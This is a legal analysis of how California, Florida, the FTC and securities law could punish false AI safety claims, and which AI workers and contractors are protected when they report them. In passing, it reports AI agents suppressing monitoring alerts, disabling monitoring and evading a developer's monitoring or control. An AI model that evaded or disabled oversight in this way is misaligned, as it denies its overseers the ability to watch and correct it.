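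The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the clause to mean that the High rating was enough to require the safeguards. It said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them, and had therefore broken commitments that SB 53 made binding.

OpenAI replied that a High rating alone does not require the safeguards, because the model must also have long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work by itself for long stretches. The company considered the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on proxy evaluations (tests of related abilities) and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

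Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one fell short. The group added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

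A court would therefore have to decide what the clause meant and, if OpenAI's reading was right, whether the model had long-range autonomy. The table shows the likely results if the Midas Project is right that the safeguards were missing.

| | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **A High rating is enough** | OpenAI broke its framework. Its claim of compliance was false but may be exempt. | Same result |
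| **Autonomy is also necessary** | No violation | OpenAI probably broke its framework. Its claim of compliance was false but exempt if it relied reasonably on its tests. |

#### Breaking the framework

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a large frontier developer must "comply with" its published framework. The good-faith exemption does not cover a breach of that framework, so to avoid a penalty OpenAI would have to show that its reading of the framework was correct, not just reasonable.

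SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, California courts may resolve a remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote the document. A framework is not a contract, but the same approach would make sense here, since the developer chooses every word and could otherwise benefit from its own poor drafting. OpenAI would no doubt answer that the people who write a technical policy know best what it was supposed to mean.

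SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework, but OpenAI presented the statement in its safety report as a clarification, so its defence still depends on the framework's original wording. If OpenAI had openly amended the clause before the release, it would have had to justify a weaker rule in public, but would have had a much better answer to the Midas Project. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them.

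#### Misstating compliance

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It also said that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the first statement was probably false or misleading, because complying with SB 53 includes complying with the framework. A challenger could easily argue that the error was material, since the safeguards concern a model that OpenAI had placed in a new risk category.

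The exemption is a much bigger obstacle here. OpenAI had published its interpretation in the safety report, where critics could read and dispute it, which is some evidence of good faith. The Attorney General would need to show that the company did not believe this interpretation or had no reasonable basis for it.

Internal records could settle the question. If the framework's drafting notes already described autonomy as a separate condition, OpenAI's position would be strong. If that interpretation first appeared a few days before the launch, after an engineer pointed out that the safeguards were missing, it would look like an excuse. The state might not get all of these records, because communications with a company's lawyers are usually privileged. But an employee who took part in the engineers' discussions could say when she first heard the interpretation.

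On the public evidence, the state would have a reasonable case that OpenAI broke its framework and a weak one that it lied about doing so. Penalties for one violation of each kind would total at most $2 million, though a court might count a continuing breach as several violations.

### What California has done since

The Attorney General's office told *Fortune* in February 2026 that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, though an undisclosed inquiry remains possible. If the one-year limit applies, the state may have only until February 2027 to seek a penalty over the release.

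Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes Rob Bonta's plan to prepare his office for this kind of work by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists" as the new laws approached. However, he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, and the title page of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. SB 53's own penalty clause therefore still appears to be unused against OpenAI or any other developer.

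False statements are nevertheless a large part of that case. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it was not following its own internal policies. These assurances resemble the statements that SB 53 covers, and Bonta might have argued that they concerned how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk. Under the Unfair Competition Law, however, he has to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public, and OpenAI cannot rely on SB 53's good-faith exemption.

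The older law also gives Bonta stronger remedies. SB 53 provides only for penalties, whereas International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That sum is far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but courts can count thousands of violations when a company repeats a claim to many people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

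Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* notes that Bonta cites the company's report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. One drawback of relying on general deception law is that a developer that publishes such findings gives prosecutors material that a more secretive competitor would withhold.

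Bonta still lacks much of the evidence he wants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, and the office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. The suit will give the state new powers to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

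California may have another route that applies only to OpenAI. When the company restructured in 2025, Bonta signed a binding agreement with it that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting. If OpenAI broke a commitment, the state might be able to enforce the agreement without proving that anyone was misled.

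### Florida's consumer protection suit

Florida has no frontier AI law, but on 1 June 2026 its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally. He described the case as the first such suit by a state. It relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which prohibits misleading and unfair business conduct. The suit makes ten claims in all, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

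The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges statements about ChatGPT's safety and reliability. OpenAI says safety is "core to our mission" and assures parents that the product is safe for teenagers. Florida counters by citing cases in which users killed themselves or others after long conversations with the chatbot, and the lack of effective age checks. On reliability, Florida objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage a user's health without disclosing that it can be wrong, and to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates "in your pocket".

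"Core to our mission" is close to puffery, vague praise that courts expect customers to discount. A specific assurance that a product is safe for teenagers is easier to disprove in court. Neither statement has much to do with catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not cover most of this case even if it applied in Florida.

Florida uses internal warnings to argue that OpenAI knew about the dangers. Its complaint alleges that the company promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling future AI systems but delivered only 1% to 2%. Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time. According to the complaint, Altman told directors at a December 2022 board meeting that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but when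 they asked for proof, they learned that the panel had not approved some of them.

Nearly all of this information came from insiders who had already spoken to journalists, testified in other litigation or resigned publicly. These are still allegations, and some rest on anonymous sources in press reports. To prove an unnamed researcher's account of a rushed test at trial, Florida would normally need the researcher's testimony or the company's records. The warnings also support some claims better than others. A one-week evaluation of GPT-4o is strong evidence against a statement that OpenAI tested the model thoroughly, but it does not by itself show that an advertisement about farming was false.

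OpenAI answered that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes and that the company keeps strengthening its safeguards. The complaint mentions two shootings. According to Action News Jax, OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects to seek real-world support and that the company had cooperated with the police in both cases.

The case seems to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether any statement was false. By mid-November 2026, Scripps News had counted at least eight states suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

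### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

A prosecutor who suspects a false statement but cannot yet prove one can try to preserve the evidence. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Florida, Texas and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face hack. They argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, but did not identify a particular statement as false.

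In their letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records. One covers earlier incidents in which its models broke into computer systems. Another covers employees' concerns, complaints and recommendations about extra safeguards for testing, which would help show what managers knew when they described the tests as controlled. The attorneys general warned that if a lawsuit followed, courts could punish the company for failing to keep this material.

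The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI take no action against employees for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities. Their letter cannot give those employees legal protection, and no court order backed their request that OpenAI stop the tests. But the demand puts the company on notice, so OpenAI would find it harder to explain later dismissing someone who had raised concerns.

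Much of the letter relies on press reports, some with inside sources. For example, the attorneys general quote a Reuters account in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests. As in Florida's suit, insiders supplied information that officials had not yet obtained through legal process.

### The Federal Trade Commission

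The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal ban on deceptive business practices. At the end of September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC usually keeps such investigations confidential. It can demand documents and testimony before it accuses anyone, so an investigation is not evidence that a company has deceived anybody.

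To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was important enough to affect their choices. It need not prove intent. In 2024 it applied this rule to claims about safety technology when it accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons. The settlement barred Evolv from making such misrepresentations and let some schools cancel their contracts.

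Frontier safety claims meet this test less easily. A school buys a scanner to find weapons, so a false claim about how well it detects them plainly affects the school's decision. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may not care whether the developer tested it for biological weapons risks, even though the public has good reason to care. The FTC would find it easier to challenge claims aimed at business customers, who might well choose between developers based on their security controls.

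The agency also generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive statement, unless the statement breaks a specific rule or an existing order. An initial case would more likely end in an order, which could require outside assessments for many years. A company that then broke the order could owe more than $50,000 per violation.

### Securities law

A false safety claim can also defraud investors. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares or other securities. It applies to listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, and to private companies that sell shares to investors or employees. In 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with securities fraud over false claims about its technology.

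Investors have sued over safety statements. In 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 workers. Shareholders claimed that Massey had misrepresented its safety record, and the company that had since bought it agreed to pay $265 million. An AI developer could face a similar suit if it said it had contained its models, an accident showed otherwise, and its share price fell.

Plaintiffs suing under Rule 10b-5 would have to prove more than the California Attorney General does under SB 53. They must show intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. Private investors must also show that they relied on the statement and that the truth, once it came out, caused their loss. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss, and it can use another provision to punish some negligent statements made when selling shares.

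Private plaintiffs need inside evidence unusually early because a 1995 federal law requires their complaint to state specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand documents from the company. Their lawyers therefore often look for former employees and quote them as confidential witnesses. The suit's survival may depend on a former safety researcher who can say that she told executives about a failed test.

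The standard is stricter for a company that sells shares to the public for the first time. If its registration statement, the document that describes the business to buyers, contains a material falsehood, investors can generally recover from the company without proving that anyone knew the statement was false. *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court's decision on misleading opinions, arose under this rule. A developer would take on more risk by describing its safety testing in a registration statement than by posting the same words on its website.

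### What each route must prove

| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Intent or carelessness | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: false statement | California's Attorney General | A materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | No proof of intent, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |
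| SB 53: broken framework | California's Attorney General | The developer did not do what its framework required | Irrelevant to the violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | State and local prosecutors; private parties that lost money or property | A practice likely to deceive the public, or one that is unfair or breaks another law | Not required for deception | Court orders; for prosecutors, up to $2,500 per violation |
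| Florida's deceptive practices act | State prosecutors; people who suffered a loss | A practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, or an unfair one | For penalties, the company knew or should have known | Court orders; up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices | Not required | An order, with penalties for breaking it |
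| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC; investors | A claim that misled investors on a material point; private investors must also prove reliance and loss | Intent or severe recklessness | Penalties for the SEC; damages for investors |

These laws also protect different audiences, so whether a false statement violates one of them can depend on who received it. In the earlier example, a developer claimed to have completed a six-week biological weapons trial but had stopped it after two weeks. SB 53 covers this claim directly, wherever the developer made it. The FTC would have to explain why the claim mattered to customers, and investors would have to connect it to a fall in their shares' value. If the claim appeared only in the developer's confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, no customer or investor would have seen it, and SB 53 would probably be the only one of these laws of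 much use.

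## Which workers are protected: employees, contractors and outside testers

The people who could prove that a safety statement is false usually work for the developer or for a firm it has hired. Whether they can come forward without risking their livelihood depends on their job and, often more, on their contract. In California, if an employed engineer and a freelance tester both see managers abandon a safety test and report it, only the engineer can count on the state's whistleblower laws.

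### Who can see a safety problem

Safety researchers see the most, because they design the tests, read the results and know which trials managers cut short. Security engineers know who can reach a model's weights, whether anyone has copied them, and how well the company isolates the agents it is testing. Other employees see only fragments, but these are sometimes enough to reveal a false statement. A communications officer has the earlier drafts of a transparency report, and someone in finance can see whether the safety team received the computing power the company promised.

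The Senate Judiciary Committee argued in its April 2025 analysis of SB 53 that most government bodies lack the expertise to judge AI models without inside information. The bill's sponsors told the committee that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know of a serious danger.

Many of the people who test models are not the developer's employees. Red-teamers attack a model to find its faults, for instance by trying to get it to explain how to produce a nerve agent. Developers hire some of them on short contracts, since a company may need a virologist for only a few weeks. Contract red-teamers know what they got the model to do, but they often don't know whether anyone fixed it. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that frontier companies frequently use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and also hire them for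 longer engagements, including management roles. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

Outside evaluation firms test models with the developer's permission, often before release. Their staff know how much time they had, what access the developer refused and what they wrote in their report. If a developer claims that "outside experts examined the model", these staff are the best witnesses to whether the claim is fair.

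Board members see less of the technical work than staff do, but more of the decisions. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give their directors a quarterly account of the safety concerns staff have raised through the internal channel and how the company responded. Former employees no longer have a job at the company to lose, but they know only what happened before they left.

### SB 53's two levels of protection

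Any employee in California may report a violation of law under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 made that statute far more useful to AI workers, because an employee can now report a breach of any of the act's new duties. LawAI's examples include a misleading safety statement, an incomplete transparency report and a failure to notify the state of a critical safety incident. A payroll clerk has the same right as the head of safety to report that their company missed the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident.

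SB 53 added a second level of protection, in section 1107.1, for reporting dangers that involve no legal violation. It applies only to covered employees, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk.

Suppose a large frontier developer discovers that its new model can sometimes evade the company's monitoring. It describes the finding accurately in its transparency report, applies the modest safeguards its framework requires, and releases the model. A researcher responsible for that risk believes the safeguards will fail and warns the Attorney General. SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. A sales manager who gave the same warning on the same evidence would not be protected under either section, because she is not a covered employee and the company has not violated any law or rule.

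This gap is widest at smaller frontier developers because they have no framework to violate. Their employees outside safety work may see an equally serious danger but have no violation to report.

LawAI also points out that the Labor Code covers only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law. A researcher in a developer's London office would normally have to rely on British law, even if the company's headquarters and models are in San Francisco. Relatives have only partial protection. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to punish an employee for a family member's protected report. But LawAI notes that SB 53's own whistleblower protections, unlike the European Union's, do not extend to relatives. This matters in the Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. If a researcher reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, her husband may have no protection from retaliation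 by an employer they share.

### Who is a "covered employee"?

Section 1107, as FindLaw reproduces it, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights that causes loss of property. On a broad reading, the definition therefore covers an engineer who manages staff passwords, because her job includes preventing unauthorised access. LawAI suggests that this reading could cover a substantial percentage of a laboratory's staff.

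On a narrow reading, the definition covers only safety staff, or only those who work on catastrophic risk. A biologist who tests whether models can help make weapons would qualify, but the password engineer would not. Even a member of the safety team might not qualify if she studied bias in hiring decisions.

LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow" and predicts that the law's many qualifications will make litigation long and expensive.

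The wording somewhat supports the broad reading. An employee qualifies if she is responsible for assessing, managing *or* addressing the risk, so any one of the three is enough, and the definition does not require a particular job title or membership of a safety team. California courts also tend to read whistleblower laws generously. But a developer could argue that the legislature chose this phrase to narrow the protected class, and that a reading that covers most of the staff would defeat that purpose. The word "responsible" also suggests an assigned duty rather than mere involvement.

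A court would probably settle between the two and look at what the employee actually did. That would be sensible, because developers write the job descriptions. If titles decided who was protected, a developer could limit its exposure by formally making five people responsible for incidents while fifty did the work.

A worker must decide whether to speak without knowing how a court would rule on her status. If she can find a violation of law in the same facts, she would be wise to report that too, since section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job.

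A covered employee may report a danger before it has hurt anyone. The list of critical safety incidents has caused some confusion about this. The San Francisco Public Press says that three of the four reportable kinds of incident require injury or death to have occurred already, but in section 1107 the list helps to define which employees are covered.

### How contractors lost their protection

The vetoed SB 1047 would have protected employees in general, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase to limit which employees it protects.

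Early drafts of SB 53 were also broad. According to the San Francisco Public Press, they could protect any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The 2 September 2025 version still protected employees and contractors, but amendments three days later removed contractors and introduced the current definition of a covered employee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for its 11 September hearing that the bill's whistleblower provisions would not protect third parties "such as red-teamers or auditors".

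The committee did not say which of the bill's opponents had asked for the change. Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who had taken part. When the newspaper requested legislative records, it received letters sent to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the newspaper the fullest explanation. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Giving too many people whistleblower protection, he said, would sharply increase the number who might use it unfairly against companies. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the laboratories' concern about trade secrets seriously.

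In their letter to the Assembly committee, the trade associations that opposed parts of the bill objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry and said that existing law already covered AI workers. They also wanted a clear limit on what workers could report, because researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. These objections applied to employees as much as to contractors, and the associations still raised them after the bill no longer covered contractors. They overstated the existing protection by citing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law passed after the Enron scandal, as protecting workers who report dangers to public safety. The act's whistleblower section concerns fraud and breaches of securities rules.

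The narrower coverage disappointed some of the bill's early supporters. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that it threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that the bill had been "winnowed down" to certain people in certain parts of a company. The governor's expert group had favoured wider coverage, including contractors and third parties. In November 2025, Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

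Trade secrets are a weak reason for the exclusion. A contractor has already seen the secrets, and SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who gives them to the press. The law also exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. Federal trade secret law gives any individual, including a contractor, immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity prevents the company from suing a contractor for misusing the secret, but the company can still end the contract.

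### What outside testers can still rely on

A tester whose contract calls her a contractor may legally be an employee. LawAI notes that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue this in court. California presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that she is free from its control, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has an independent trade in the same kind of work. A company that makes models would struggle to show that testing them is outside its usual business. But the law exempts many professional and business-to-business contracts from this strict test, so a virologist with her own consultancy might well remain a contractor.

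An employee of an evaluation firm, by contrast, has protection against her own employer under section 1102.5. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that the section also covers reports of wrongdoing by someone other than the employer. So if she tells the Attorney General that a developer lied about her firm's tests, she can argue that the firm may not fire her for it. She has no such protection if she reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of law, because SB 53's second level covers only the frontier developer's own employees.

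The testing firm itself has no protection, so the developer can cancel its contract or refuse it access to the next model. A firm that depends on a few developers for its income, or for the access its research requires, has good reason to discourage its staff from reporting one of them. Members of the public, including contractors and evaluators, may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but this right does not protect them from the consequences of reporting.

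California has since added a limited safeguard. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the official digest of a law enacted on 9 September 2026, says that registered AI auditors may not prevent employees from specified kinds of whistleblowing or retaliate against them for it. A violation can lead to removal from the state's register and referral to the Attorney General. Like section 1102.5, this rule applies to the auditor and not to the developer that hired it.

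The rule also covers only some testers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that a covered audit assesses the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. A firm that only tries to make a model misbehave may not be conducting a covered audit. Auditors must register starting in January 2029, although an executive order of 18 September 2026 directed the state to open the register during 2027.

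The same order told officials to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether the state should place independent verifiers on site at frontier developers, which could put many more outsiders inside the laboratories. None of the proposals that Mondaq lists for the officials to consider would protect those verifiers from retaliation by the developer. The verifiers would see much of what employees see. Unless the developer was legally obliged to admit them, it could respond to an unwelcome report by asking their firm to send someone else.

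### New York's missing employee section

New York also dropped whistleblower provisions from its frontier AI law. In September 2025, the California Assembly committee described the RAISE Act as protecting employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. An amendment deleted that section, and the final act has no employee section. The committee linked to an early version of the bill, so the deletion may have come before the legislature's final vote, well ahead of the March 2026 amendments.

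Industry lobbying shaped the final act, but it does not clearly explain this deletion. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to align the act with SB 53. California put SB 53's whistleblower provisions in its Labor Code, so copying SB 53's disclosure rules would not have included them. The newspaper says New York would rely on its existing law instead.

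That law is section 740 of the New York Labor Law, and since 2022 it has covered more people than SB 53 does. It protects current and former employees, and individuals who work as independent contractors to further the employer's business and are not themselves employers. They may report a violation of law, or a practice they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Their job need not involve safety, and the danger need not threaten 50 people. LawAI notes that the law covers significant harm to a single person.

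A freelance red-teamer in Manhattan therefore has better protection than one doing the same work in San Francisco. Section 740 is less helpful to the staff of evaluation firms, because it refers to the practices of "the employer" and a firm could argue that this excludes a report about a client. A board member who does not otherwise work for the company would also struggle to qualify.

In another commentary, LawAI argued that special protection for AI workers who report violations of law would probably be redundant in California unless it added something new, such as covering reports of dangers to the public. By that reasoning, New York had less need than California for a special section. But the deleted section of the RAISE Act would have made it clear to AI workers that the law covered them, and it carried its own penalty. Under section 740, a worker who suffers retaliation normally has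 to bring the case herself.

### Illinois

Illinois workers can rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, whatever further protection SB 315 may give them. Since January 2025, the general act has protected employees who report in good faith that their employer is breaking the law or creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Once most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, a developer that breaches its duties under SB 315 will be breaking the law, and the general act will protect its employees if they report the breach in good faith.

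The Whistleblower Act does not extend to genuine independent contractors. Like section 740, it concerns the employer's own conduct, so it may not help an auditor's employee who reports a client. That weakness will matter more once SB 315's annual audits begin. The auditor's duty to describe material deviations gives a junior team member an official way to raise a problem, but it helps her less if her managers want to leave the problem out to keep the client happy. Workers and auditors can check the text of SB 315 for any additional protection.

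### Should the protected class be narrow or wide?

The main argument for protecting only a narrow class of workers is that it produces better reports. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are likely to be best placed to judge the risks. A salesperson may mistake a routine test failure for an emergency, and the Attorney General's office has limited expertise to tell the difference.

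The law protects a worker only if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so someone who passes on a rumour will usually not be protected, whatever her job. Limiting protection by job therefore mainly affects workers outside the safety team who have good evidence, such as a data-centre technician who saw a model's weights being taken out of the building, or a manager who read the safety team's warning and saw her colleagues ignore it.

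Protecting only a narrow class of workers can make good reports less likely. If only fifteen people at a company qualify, managers can guess who spoke to the Attorney General. Some of the fifteen may also have approved the tests in question and not want anyone to re-examine them.

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for other dangerous industries (aviation, motor vehicles and railways) and found that all the federal laws cover contractors as well as employees. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of the private firms that serve listed companies. The Court pointed to Enron, where outside accountants and lawyers were in a position to see the fraud. Firms that evaluate AI models are in a similar position.

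Protecting contractors is harder in practice because testing contracts are short and many end without renewal, so retaliation can look like an ordinary end to the work. A developer that feared a lawsuit each time a contract ended might hire fewer outside testers, which California allows. This is a stronger objection than the one about trade secrets, but it justifies drafting the law carefully rather than excluding contractors. A law could protect individual testers from early termination and blacklisting without guaranteeing them another contract. New York already covers individual contractors in every industry.

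The case for protecting a wide class of workers is therefore stronger, at least when they report confidentially to public authorities. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect such a class, including independent contractors.

### Protection by role

The table assumes that each person works in the relevant state and reports to its attorney general with reasonable grounds. The Illinois column covers only the general Whistleblower Act.

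| Role | California: violation of law | California: catastrophic risk that breaks no law | New York, section 740 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who tests for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Security engineer | Yes | Yes on the broad reading | Yes | Yes |
| Sales or finance employee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freelance red-teamer | Only if legally an employee | Only if legally an employee responsible for such risks | Yes, unless she is herself an employer | Only if legally an employee |
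| Employee of an evaluation firm | Against her own firm, but not the developer | No | Doubtful for reports about a client | Doubtful for reports about a client |
| Evaluation firm | No | No | No | No |
| Board member with no other role | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Former employee who first reports after leaving | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |

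## What a worker may report, and to whom

California protects a report only if it concerns the right kind of problem and goes to the right recipient. Under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, any employee may report a violation of law. Under section 1107.1, a covered employee (one responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents) may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The two sections list different recipients, so a worker with a sound complaint can lose protection by sending it to the wrong one.

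### Reporting a violation of law

Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* reproduces the state's general whistleblower statute, which lets an employee report a violation of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She may tell a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and she may testify before a public body holding an inquiry. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation. Her belief may prove wrong, as long as the facts she knows reasonably support it.

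The statute applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". This matters to safety staff because their job includes reporting failed tests. If a red-team leader's routine memo tells her manager that the company has broken its framework, the memo can be a protected disclosure. Section 1107.1 has no such phrase, so a developer could argue that it doesn't protect a researcher who reported a danger as part of her job. That argument looks weak, because section 1107.1 specifically protects people whose job is to handle these risks.

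The ban on false statements lets employees report many safety problems that would otherwise break no law. Suppose a large frontier developer uses software to monitor its AI agents for dangerous behaviour, and the software misses a third of their sessions. That may be poor practice, but it is not itself illegal. If the company has announced that it monitors every session, however, any employee who has seen the logs can report the announcement as materially false, without having to estimate how many people an unmonitored agent might kill.

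She also does not have to know what the executives believed. If they made the announcement reasonably and in good faith, it did not violate SB 53. But if she sees a plain conflict between the logs and the announcement, she can have reasonable cause to suspect a violation, even without access to the executives' emails. LawAI notes that employees can for the first time correct companies' statements about their safety frameworks, but only by reporting to the authorities.

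An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, listed false or misleading statements about "critical risk" as a separate ground for a protected report. The final act replaced that ground with any violation of SB 53, so employees can also report violations such as an unexplained change to a framework.

The Labor Code's wider definition of a critical safety incident does not govern the company's duty to report. An employee who reads only the Labor Code could therefore wrongly conclude that her company broke the law by failing to report a theft of model weights that caused only financial loss.

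### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

A report of danger must meet a much stricter test. The worker must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the single-incident rule and the listed routes to harm all limit what she can report. The danger to the public must also be "specific and substantial".

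Federal law has long used almost the same words to protect government employees who report a danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. If California courts borrowed this approach, reporting a general fear that future models will be dangerous would not be enough for protection. A warning that a particular model, due for release next week, had guided novices through most of the steps to making a nerve agent would have a much better chance.

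The casualty threshold excludes serious but smaller dangers. For example, the risk that a model could disable one hospital's computers and kill ten patients would not qualify. LawAI observes that, under this wording, a risk of 49 deaths seems not to be bad enough to report. The threshold mainly excludes dangers that are obviously local, and the exact number will seldom decide a case. A worker who reasonably fears the release of a nerve agent need not calculate whether it would kill 40 people or 60.

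The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up over separate incidents. LawAI gives the example of a model that could cause hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. A chatbot that encouraged many isolated users to harm themselves would fit this description, and would probably also fall outside the listed routes.

Those routes exclude most harm that people direct. If a criminal gang uses a model to attack a power grid and supervises it throughout, the attack does not count as autonomous, however large it is. CEB's guide for lawyers, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), overstates the protection. It gives the example of a security analyst who discovers that someone is exploiting a model to launch automated attacks on critical infrastructure, and says SB 53 protects her when she reports it. She could rely on the danger ground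 only if the attacks lacked meaningful human oversight or the model had evaded control. Otherwise she would need to identify a violation.

The definition also leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Tech Policy Press objects that lawful government activity can be deadly, and cites the atomic tests in Nevada. The danger ground would not protect a researcher who believed that a lawful military use of her company's model could cause mass casualties.

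### Reporting inside the company

A manager can usually act faster than any official. She can rerun a test, correct a draft or delay a release, and she does not need anyone to explain the technology to her. But she knows who made the report, she may have made the decision in question, and SB 53 does not require her to reply.

A worker who reports a danger has fewer colleagues to choose from than one who reports a violation. Section 1107.1 protects her if she tells someone with authority over her, or another *covered* employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company lawyer may be neither, so a researcher who reports a danger to the legal department might lack the protection she would have had for reporting a violation to the same lawyer.

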